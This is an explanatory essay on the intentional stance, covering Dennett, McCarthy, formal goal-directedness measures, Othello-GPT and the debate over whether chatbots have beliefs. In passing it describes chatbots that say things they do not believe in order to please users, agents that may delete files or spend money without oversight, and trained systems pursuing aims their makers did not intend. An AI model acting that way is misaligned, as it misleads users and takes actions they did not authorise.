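# Attributing beliefs and intentions to machines, and how accurate the resulting expectations are for conversational AI

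## Three ways to predict a machine, and four questions about its mind

People often explain what a machine does by saying what it wants, thinks or intends. A driver says that the navigation system thinks the car is still on the motorway. A chess player says that the computer is after her queen. The same people may well class the machine as an artefact, an object made for a purpose, and see no conflict. The habit is old, but chatbots (conversational AI systems built on large language models) give people more occasion for it than earlier machines did, because they produce fluent language about almost anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also act on what these systems tell them. A wrong idea of what the machine is doing can therefore cause harm.

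Much of the vocabulary for discussing the habit comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked it out on a chess computer.

### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how an opponent might predict the computer's next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

Taking the design stance means predicting a thing's behaviour from what its makers built it to do. Someone who has the chess program can follow its instructions by hand and work out its reply to any move. The predictor can choose the level of detail, considering parts that generate strategies, parts that multiply and divide, or single transistors. At every level the predictor assumes that each part works as designed, so the prediction fails when something breaks. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell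 from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

The physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, ignoring its purpose. For the chess computer this would mean tracing the electrical energy of each keystroke through the circuits until a move comes out, which Dennett thought pointless but possible in principle. In practice people take the physical stance toward computers mostly when they break down. A computer may fail to respond because it is unplugged or has flood water in it, and studying its program would not reveal either fault.

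The opponent at the board has neither the time nor the knowledge for either method. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict by following the code. The opponent's best option is to work out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the machine to play it. Predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is called taking the intentional stance. It assumes that the machine is working properly and is well designed, so an unnoticed weakness in the program can make the prediction wrong. The prediction can also fail if the opponent misjudges what information the machine has, if several moves are equally good, or if the opponent plays too poorly to find the best move. The last problem now affects every human player, since none can beat today's chess programs. A grandmaster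 can predict with great confidence that the machine will win, but can say much less about how it will do so.

One person can take all three stances toward a chess computer in an afternoon: the intentional stance while playing against it, the design stance while improving its program, and the physical stance while repairing its hardware. Dennett regarded the choice as purely practical, not as a choice between rival theories of what the computer is. A player who refuses on principle to think about what the computer is trying to do makes no logical mistake, but she will lose.

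### The recipe

Dennett later wrote the intentional stance down as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The predictions depend mostly on how the predictor decides what the agent ought to believe and want. The predictor assumes that the agent believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The predictor also assumes that the agent has basic desires (for a person, survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain) and wants whatever it sees as a means to satisfying them. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation. A man can believe that there is a snake on the barstool,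 for example, but only because something made him seem to see one. The predictor starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as the agent makes mistakes.

Suppose a player leaves a knight where the computer could take it. She treats the computer as a rational opponent. It has the rules and the position of every piece, so she attributes to it the belief that taking the knight would lose it a rook a few moves later. Its aim is to win, so she also attributes to it a desire to keep the rook. She therefore predicts that it won't take the knight. Like most such predictions, this rules out a move without identifying the one the computer will make. Perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in an ordinary position are reasonable, and the intentional stance narrows the prediction to those.

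Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. Standing under a tree shows that a man believes it is raining only if he also wants to stay dry. Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people first adjust what they think the other person knew or how much he cared, and doubt his rationality only when those adjustments fail. This makes the method robust, but it also makes it easy to patch a bad explanation after the event. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner distrusted all talk of beliefs and desires for roughly this reason. Dennett replied that such talk also yields predictions made in advance that anyone can test, such as that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians will say thirty-five when asked what seven times five is.

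Attributing beliefs and desires to something that talks is more complicated, because it can also say what it believes and wants. Dennett argued that the concept of belief applies to a speaker only if most of what the speaker believes is true and the speaker believes most of what it claims to believe. We can safely assume both conditions hold for people, but we can't assume either for a chatbot, and the second is especially hard to check.

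### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms cover some of the same ground, and researchers have often used them interchangeably.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. Some philosophers use "the intentional stance" as another name for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997). *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) rightly distinguishes the two. In that paper, folk psychology includes everything people commonly hold about minds, including that tired people are irritable and that robots have no minds. People take the intentional stance when they use these ideas to predict what a particular agent will do next.

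Theory of mind, in developmental psychology, is the capacity to understand that another person's mental states can differ from one's own and can be wrong about the world. In the standard test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box, because she wants her marble" fails the test but still takes the intentional stance toward Sally, because the child explains her behavior by what she wants and thinks. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) therefore argue in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* that experiments on theory of mind should compare true beliefs with false ones, while experiments on the intentional stance should compare explanations by mental states with explanations by design or physics.

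Anthropomorphism is broader still. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, define it as attributing humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents. They expect people to do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when people badly want to understand what the agent is doing, and when they want company. A player who expects the chess computer to guard its rook attributes information and a goal to it. If she also says it is getting nervous, she has gone well beyond the intentional stance. Dennett admitted that his method was a sort of anthropomorphizing but thought it innocent, because the only human categories it uses are rationality, perception and action.

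A related term, the ELIZA effect, means reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. It is named after a simple chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Calling somebody's view of a chatbot an instance of the ELIZA effect therefore implies that the view is mistaken. Freire and colleagues define anthropomorphism without that implication, as an attribution that may or may not be warranted.

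The word "intentional" often misleads people at first. In philosophy, intentionality means aboutness. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing. Intending to do something is only one of the states that have this property, alongside beliefs, hopes and fears. The intentional stance takes its name from aboutness, so someone can take it without any view on whether the machine meant to do what it did. A chess program has internal states that represent the current position and are in that sense about the board, though Dennett and Haugeland report that many philosophers think such states get their meaning from the people who built and use the program. Whether the program meant to sacrifice its bishop is a separate question. Likewise, a chatbot's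 false sentence about Paris is about Paris, but that alone does not show that the chatbot intended to deceive.

### Four questions

Thellman and Ziemke, who work on how people interact with robots, found that studies of the intentional stance kept running different questions together. They separated four:

1. Do machines have minds? (the reality question)
2. Do people think that machines have minds? (the belief question)
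3. What mental states do people ascribe to machines? (the attribution question)
4. Does ascribing mental states help people to predict what machines do? (the intentional stance question)

Their example of how the answers can differ is a cartoon in which Donald Duck chases the chipmunks Chip and Dale, who are stealing his popcorn. Donald is a series of drawings and has no mind, and no adult viewer thinks he has one, so the answer to the first two questions is no. Yet the viewer ascribes to him anger and a desire to get the popcorn back. This is useful because it leads her to expect that Donald will keep up the chase, which studying the ink and celluloid would not do.

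With machines too, people who have just described a robot's behaviour in mental terms may deny that it has a mind when asked directly. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that direct questions are a poor way to learn what people ascribe to robots, because people may think they are being asked what robots really are. Experimenters have since found various ways to avoid this problem. People may also predict a chatbot well while convinced that it has no mind, or badly while convinced that it has one.

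Researchers disagree about how independent these questions are. Thellman and Ziemke treat whether machines have minds as irrelevant to whether the intentional stance works on them, which they can do because they set aside Dennett's account of what beliefs are. On that account, called interpretationism, having a belief consists in behaving in ways that ascribing the belief predicts well. If so, evidence that the intentional stance works on a machine is also evidence that the machine has beliefs, and answering the fourth question largely answers the first. Critics reply that even a thermostat would then have beliefs. Researchers can measure how well people predict chatbots without settling this dispute, but what the results show about whether chatbots have beliefs depends on it.

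In 2019, Thellman and Ziemke thought it beyond dispute that people take the intentional stance toward robots, but found that researchers had hardly examined whether doing so helps.

### How a chatbot is made

Developers start building a chatbot by pre-training a neural network, which is a large web of simple numerical units. They feed it an enormous amount of text and train it to predict what comes next in each document. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, argues that predicting text well takes more than a feel for common phrases. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants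 himself, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text. To make it converse, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and have the model write the assistant's next turn. They then train it further on such dialogues, in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good answers and reinforce the tendencies that led to responses that human raters preferred or, in subjects like mathematics and programming, that passed an automatic check. Finally, they combine the model with other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. So "the chatbot wants to help" could be about the model, the whole product, or the assistant whose lines the model writes. Marks and colleagues regard that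 assistant as something like a character in a story, and think it much safer to ascribe beliefs and goals to the character than to the model.

The design stance is harder to take with a conversational AI than with the chess computer, because nobody wrote the instructions that turn a question into an answer. Training produced billions of weights, and a person cannot follow them as one might follow a program. Someone who knows what the training rewarded can still take a looser design stance. For example, they might expect a system trained on the preferences of human raters to lean toward answers that people like to hear. A user who knows nothing about the training has little to go on except the beliefs and desires they attribute to the system.

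Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them to do so because it improves results on hard problems. These steps are usually called a "chain of thought", or more plainly, reasoning text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until somebody grinds it and stays dry until somebody drowns it. A model without reasoning text answered "sugar cube" and then explained, line by line, why this fitted. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and correctly answered the coffee bean. The second response reads like a record of somebody thinking, but it may or may not accurately record what produced the answer. Models can write fluent justifications even for wrong answers, as the first model did for "sugar cube".

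Developers can also give a model tools by connecting it to a web browser, a memory store or a whole computer. Software carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it as new text, and this cycle can repeat for many steps with little human oversight. These systems are called AI agents, and the user typically gives them a goal in ordinary language. People take the intentional stance even more naturally toward agents, because there is an explicit goal and a series of actions that serve it or fail to. Misjudging an agent can also do more harm. Someone who misjudges a chatbot that only talks gets a bad answer she can ignore, but an agent with access to her files and bank account may delete the files or spend the money before she finds out. However, an agent's actions can leave a log, which people can use to check the system's own account of what it did.

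## The case for crediting chatbots with beliefs and desires

People disagree about what kind of fact a belief is. Some compare having a belief to having a virus. Either a woman's head contains something that amounts to believing there is milk in the fridge or it doesn't, and a good enough brain science could find out even if she refused to talk. Others compare it to having style, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett thought each comparison was half right. He held that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and checking whether its predictions come true.

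Interpretationism offers the most direct argument for crediting chatbots with beliefs and desires, because it replaces a question about their inner nature with one about whether ascribing these states predicts their behaviour. Since anybody can describe anything in mental terms, ascribing beliefs is justified only if it predicts behaviour that no simpler description predicts.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

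Dennett compared the intentional stance with astrology, another strategy for predicting people. If star charts predicted some people's lives, we could call those people astrological systems and would want to know why the method worked on them. As far as anyone knows, no such people exist, whereas the intentional stance works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time.

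A physicist might object that this only reflects our ignorance. Dennett answered by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from the motion of particles but have no notion of belief. A Martian and a human overhear a woman learn on the telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction after a vast calculation, but cannot explain how the human made it so easily. The Martian also misses that the car would still have arrived with the wine if the husband had taken another road or gone to another shop, even though the particles would have moved quite differently.

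In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) described such regularities in terms of compression. If a picture made of black and white dots can be rebuilt from a description shorter than a list of every dot, it contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. "He wants to bring wine" is a short description of many possible movements, and on Dennett's view that is why the desire is real.

The computer scientist John McCarthy reached a similar position from an engineering perspective. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he called ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. Even a programmer with a program's complete code has reasons to ascribe beliefs to it. She usually can't observe the program's current state,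 and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. She may also find a fault faster by asking which false belief the program has than by reading the code line by line.

When the upstairs of his house was too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, the downstairs controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. Mental terms described the possible faults, and the last description identified the part for the plumber to replace.

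McCarthy also imagined robots living in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. People have shown how to build whole computers out of its patterns. Each robot would know the rule and the starting position exactly. It could simulate its world, but the simulation would run slower than the world itself and never catch up with the present. McCarthy argued that to compete or cooperate with the others, a robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them and expect them to act accordingly. He offered no proof, but the example counts against treating mental descriptions as a stopgap until we learn how the mechanism works, which is tempting with chatbots because their developers can inspect every weight.

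McCarthy listed several standards for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, should change sensibly as new information comes in, and should make the machine's actions look like ways of reaching its goals. If the machine talks, we should count its assertions among its beliefs unless we also credit it with a reason to lie. If two ascriptions explain the same behaviour, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs, which means ascribing none to a stone that never does anything.

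### Putting a number on "predicts better"

The condition that no simpler description works as well is vague. Two groups of researchers have made it exact, using different standards of comparison.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description states directly how inputs lead to outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts whatever actions serve it, with some allowance for mistakes. Both assign a probability to each action that an observer sees. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole sequence under each description, and Bayes' rule then says how far the observer should change her mind:

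odds after watching = odds before watching × (likelihood under the agent description ÷ likelihood under the device description)

Suppose that she watches ten moves, and that each had a probability of 0.9 under the agent description and 0.5 under the device description. The likelihood of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, under the first and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, under the second, a ratio of about 357. If she began with odds of only 1 to 100 that the agent description was right, she should now put them at about 3.6 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 78 per cent.

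With so few moves, the result depends heavily on the starting odds. Orseau and colleagues give both descriptions even odds, which here would put the probability of the agent description above 99 per cent. A sceptic who started at 1 to 100,000 would still favour the device description by 280 to 1, though another ten such moves would bring her to slightly better than even odds on the agent description. The result depends just as much on how well the rival description predicts the moves. If somebody finds a simple rule that also gives each move a probability of 0.9, the ratio falls to 1 and the moves are evidence for neither description.

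The starting weights can favor shorter descriptions. One standard choice halves a description's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A falling stone is then classed as a device, because Newton's laws explain its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. Orseau and colleagues contrast the stone with part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. This part is the network that proposed moves by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary network weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The argument carries over to chatbots largely because their networks are just as opaque as AlphaGo's.

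They tried the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The device descriptions were rules that gave the triangle's next move based on its last move and what lay in front of it. The table gives the negative log-likelihood for each path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

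| What the triangle did | Device description | Agent description |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A one-line rule predicts the triangle's wall-following path so well that attributing a goal to it adds nothing, even though an onlooker might easily say that it wants to avoid walls. On the detour, the triangle took 66 steps where 36 would have done, yet the agent description still scored better than the device description, so an agent can be rather bad at getting what it wants. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scored worse than the device description (92.1 against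 64.5, where lower is better), but it scored far better, at 30.3, once the researchers allowed for a change of goal. Each permitted change reduces the description's predictive credit, so the method can't support an agent description in which the goal changes at every step.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal with pure chance instead of with a rule. They take a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function *U* that scores outcomes, and ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues *U* than by guessing at random. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

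$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_{D})-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π gives the probability that the system makes each choice in each situation. Each *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information on which it depends, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The set Π_U contains model agents that pursue *U* with every possible degree of skill, each behaving as randomly as its skill allows. The first logarithm measures how well a model agent predicts the system's real choices, and the second measures how well random guessing does. The formula averages the difference over the system's behaviour and takes the highest result among the model agents.

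In their example, a mouse smells cheese to the left or the right and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best model agent does the same, and the average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. A coin toss would average −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

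MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over pure chance, and the results of their second experiment fit that interpretation. They trained agents to reach a target region in a grid and made the region larger and larger. The score for that goal fell, because success is weaker evidence that an agent was trying when many paths lead to it. When they had the method search for the goal that best predicted the agents' behavior, the score stayed high, because the agents were heading for the nearest squares of the region and a narrower goal described them better. The measure can therefore identify a more specific goal than the one rewarded in training.

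The measure's most important limit for chatbots is that any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets a perfect score for the "goal" of producing exactly the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text would tell us little. The goal has to concern something beyond the words, such as the result of a game or the state of a file. Computing the score also requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, so a transcript alone isn't enough, and the computation may be impractical for large systems.

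Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such numbers measure anything objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or store it for later, and every goal can be split further like this. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They also point out that the standard model has one agent acting in an otherwise passive world, and that the calculations quickly become intractable when two agents respond to each other, as a chatbot and its user do.

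An interpretationist can grant most of this. Once somebody has fixed the outcomes and the options, the score is a matter of fact, and an observer can often tell two candidate goals apart by changing the situation, for instance by swapping in a different kind of cheese. McCarthy expected the remaining ambiguity about beliefs to shrink, as it does with coded messages. A very short message may have several sensible solutions, but a long one almost never does. Nobody has shown that this holds for the beliefs of a system as varied as a chatbot. Researchers can compute these measures for small artificial worlds, but the claim that the intentional stance works better than its rivals for a chatbot still rests on informal judgement.

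### Two tests for chatbots

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires internal states that represent the world, stable dispositions to act, or both. They examine whether chatbots have each.

They are confident about representation. They collect five conditions that philosophers have proposed for it. Internal states should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, support something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process that selected them for representing it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included no board or rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves.

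The researchers then trained probes, which are simple, separate programs for reading a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This showed that the activity carried the information, but not that the model used it. So the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Goldstein and Levinstein add evidence from full-sized chatbots. When Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote poetry, they found that it activated candidate rhyme words before it began the line that would end in one.

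Some evidence counts against this. Other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT works out its moves with thousands of narrow rules of thumb. Language models that have learned "A is B" can also fail on "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein take such results to mean that the representations are messy and depend heavily on context. That seems fair for Othello-GPT, because altering the internal board altered the moves. It's less clear how far a result from a toy model applies to what a chatbot represents about its user, for example.

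Dispositions to act are harder to establish. For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A system can represent the world in detail and still behave too haphazardly to have beliefs or desires. Producing only text doesn't by itself rule them out, since we would ascribe beliefs to a person who could act only by typing. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which are chatbots that can edit files and run programs. They divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try another plan when one fails. "It believes the bug is in this file and wants the tests to pass" is a natural description of this behaviour, and the description concerns more than the agent's words, as MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires.

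Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. Users set the agents' goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and their tendencies come from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The first reason seems the weakest, since an employee who is assigned a report can still want to finish it. The second has weakened somewhat as developers connect agents to lasting memory.

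They regard instability as the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving one set of goals. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour, and the chatbot may often say things it doesn't believe.

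The first reply is better because it leaves predictions within a conversation that somebody can check, though it gives up any claim about what "ChatGPT" wants in general. The second still treats ChatGPT as a single agent, but it is much harder to defend. Dennett's account of belief in speakers requires that they believe most of what they claim to believe, and McCarthy allowed exceptions only where we can also ascribe a goal that explains the lie. "It wants to please" could explain almost any answer after the fact, so the second reply works only if we can also use that goal to predict which answers people will get. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves conclude that the evidence on action is inconclusive.

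Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) give a shorter argument for a firmer conclusion. As Goldstein and Levinstein report it, chatbots can answer questions and make suggestions, and anything that can do these things has beliefs and desires. The argument starts from how we ordinarily describe chatbots, so it will persuade only people who already take those descriptions literally.

The philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) describes chatbots as minimal cognitive agents, to which belief applies by degrees. This view can accommodate mixed evidence without a yes-or-no verdict. He also distinguishes shallow mental states from deep ones. Belief is shallow, so we can reasonably attribute it to a system that behaves in the right ways across enough situations, whatever its internal workings. Nausea is deep because feeling sick takes more than acting sick, and a chatbot that wrote convincingly about its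 nausea would give us little reason to think it had any. The distinction lets someone credit a chatbot with the belief that Paris is in France without crediting it with feelings. Critics can still dispute which states are shallow, and desire is a difficult case because people often think of wanting something as partly a feeling.

### Thermostats and lecterns

The oldest objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs too freely. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and it does exactly what it "wants". Dennett replied that this description lets us predict nothing we didn't already know. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives the same result. A lectern has only one option, so a random guess is always right and the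 gain over chance is zero.

McCarthy ascribed exactly three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He admitted that he did this partly to provoke. The beliefs don't cover the weather, or even whether the heating is on. Ascribing them is only modestly useful because everyone understands how a thermostat works, but it has some use because the same three beliefs describe thermostats with quite different mechanisms.

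The two formal measures disagree about the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short and predict the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues' formula, however, gives a thermostat that always switches correctly the highest score possible for a choice between on and off, because random switching would predict its behaviour badly. Predicting better than chance is easy, so to support the claim that a chatbot has beliefs, the intentional stance should predict its behaviour better than the best simple rule anyone can find. The stance failed that test with the triangle that turned at walls.

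Dennett accepted the thermostat as the lowest case on a scale of things that can be credited with beliefs, which makes it a useful comparison for a chatbot. A one-line rule predicts what a thermostat will do, but nobody has such a rule for what a coding agent will do over an afternoon's work. Assuming that the agent "is trying to get the tests to pass" predicts a good deal of it.

### The machine with every answer stored

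In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can carry on any hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies would make it seem to have many beliefs and desires, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own. If he was right, behaving correctly is not enough for having a mind.

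Some interpretationists answer that nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. If ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> conversations of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block had anticipated this answer. His argument is about what belief is, so the machine only has to be conceivable. Measuring predictive gain doesn't help the interpretationists either. A full description of the table would be astronomically long, so Orseau and colleagues' method would favour calling the machine an agent.

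A stronger reply is that chatbots don't work like this, and it rests on evidence about their internal workings. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the related charge that language models only memorise. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves, and researchers trained a version of Othello-GPT only on games that began with three of them. It did equally well on games that began with the fourth, though it had seen none in training. Neel Nanda and colleagues watched a small network learn a type of addition where numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. At first it got the training examples right and new ones wrong, as a lookup table would. Much later in training, it developed a general method based on rotations around a circle, and then lost the memorised answers.

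An interpretationist who gives this reply, ruling out Block's machine because of how it works inside, has accepted that the inside matters. She has moved from Dennett's position toward the view that beliefs are internal states with the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect that, under this second view, it will be easier to settle whether chatbots have beliefs, because researchers have complete access to the network's internal activity. A strict interpretationist can instead accept that Block's impossible machine would have beliefs. Most people find that hard to believe, but it doesn't commit her to any claim about machines that could exist.

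### Whether "wants" means the same thing

Another objection is that although the intentional stance predicts what machines do, it doesn't credit them with the same states as people. If a woman wants the room to be warmer, we can expect her to turn up the heating, close a window, put on a jumper, complain to the landlord, or ask a friend whether she is cold too. If a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, we can expect it only to switch on the heating. Because "wanting" supports many predictions about the woman and only one about the thermostat, the word seems to mean different things in the two cases.

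Dennett replied by imagining a better thermostat. It would have an eye to spot shivering occupants, an ear so that people could tell it they were cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. Each addition gives it another way to learn about the temperature, and further additions could give it other ways to change it. Saying that it "wants the room warmer" would gradually come closer to supporting the range of predictions it supports for a person, and Dennett saw no point along the way where a real desire appears. McCarthy took the precaution of ascribing mental qualities one at a time. His thermostat believes that the room is too cold without having the concept of cold or the other beliefs that would accompany that thought in a person.

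A coding agent that "wants the tests to pass" falls somewhere between the thermostat and the woman. Given that description, we can rightly expect the agent to try a second fix when the first one fails, and to look for the error in files nobody mentioned. But if the agent has no lasting memory, we shouldn't expect it to return to the problem tomorrow. We would expect all of this from a human programmer, and people who expect the same from the agent will be wrong about some of it.

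## The case that chatbots have no intentions, or only a character's

Someone can agree that "it wants the tests to pass" predicts much of what a coding agent does and still deny that the agent wants anything. Some sceptics think this way of talking is a mistake. Others think it is fine as long as we apply it to the character that the chatbot plays, just as we can say that Hamlet wants revenge without thinking that the actor does.

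### Does text prediction already explain everything?

People who call these attributions mistakes usually argue that we can already explain what a chatbot does without beliefs or intentions, because it continues text in a likely way using patterns from its training data. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who called a language model an impressive statistical algorithm that doesn't think or consider.

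Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that this argument needs two further claims: that we cannot accept both the explanation by text prediction and the explanation by beliefs, and that the explanation by text prediction is better.

Shevlin doubts that they compete, and draws on a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982, which describes a process at three levels. For the way people sense temperature, the computational level describes what the process is for, which is noticing whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The algorithmic level describes the steps, in which the nervous system compares how fast its warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors are firing. The implementational level describes the physical parts, from nerve endings in the skin to the brain. Learning about the nerves is no reason to deny that the process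 detects heat.

Likewise, the fact that a chatbot's network multiplies large tables of numbers and predicts the next word doesn't rule out its having beliefs. If it did, the firing of neurons would rule out beliefs in people. A sceptic can accept that consequence, as a few philosophers do, or explain why a lower-level description excludes beliefs only in machines. Marr's scheme doesn't show that chatbots do have beliefs, though, because we can also describe a pocket calculator at all three levels, and it has no beliefs in any meaningful sense.

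Calling a chatbot a next-word predictor also explains less about how it works than it seems to, because so many different tasks fit that format. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and that predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. A network might learn to do either by reasoning or by some shortcut, and we can't tell which just from knowing that its developers trained it to predict text.

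This is why they doubt that text prediction is the better explanation. It is simpler because it doesn't involve mental states, but it fits whatever the chatbot writes, so we can predict almost nothing from it. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers where Sally will look for her marble. If we conclude that it can keep track of false beliefs, we should expect it to pass other tests of that ability, and we can check. A sceptic might use the text-prediction account to predict that the chatbot will fail once somebody changes the story slightly, but that prediction depends on a narrower hypothesis, that the chatbot is matching surface patterns. A system trained to predict text could do that or could have learned the general ability.

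The slogan fails, but the narrower hypothesis is a serious rival to mental explanations and sometimes predicts behavior better. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees his injured son says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Chatbots still gave this answer when people rewrote the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. The error is what we would expect if they had learned that this riddle goes with this answer, but not if they understood who is related to whom. Grzankowski and colleagues caution against concluding that such a system can't reason at all, because people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark.

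### Borrowed aims

A shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses it that way. The philosopher John Searle called this derived intentionality, in contrast to the original intentionality of the person who wrote the list. He thought that only conscious beings have the original kind. On this view, a chatbot's sentence is about Paris in the same way that the list is about milk, and "the chatbot wants to help" is short for "its developers want it to be helpful."

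Dennett replied that natural selection designed people, so if having a designer made a thing's aims borrowed, ours would be borrowed too. Anyone who ties original intentionality to consciousness will find this unconvincing. A more practical problem with the claim that machines borrow their makers' aims is that trained systems don't reliably have the aims their makers intended. For example, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a region of a grid, and the agents learned to head for the region's nearest squares.

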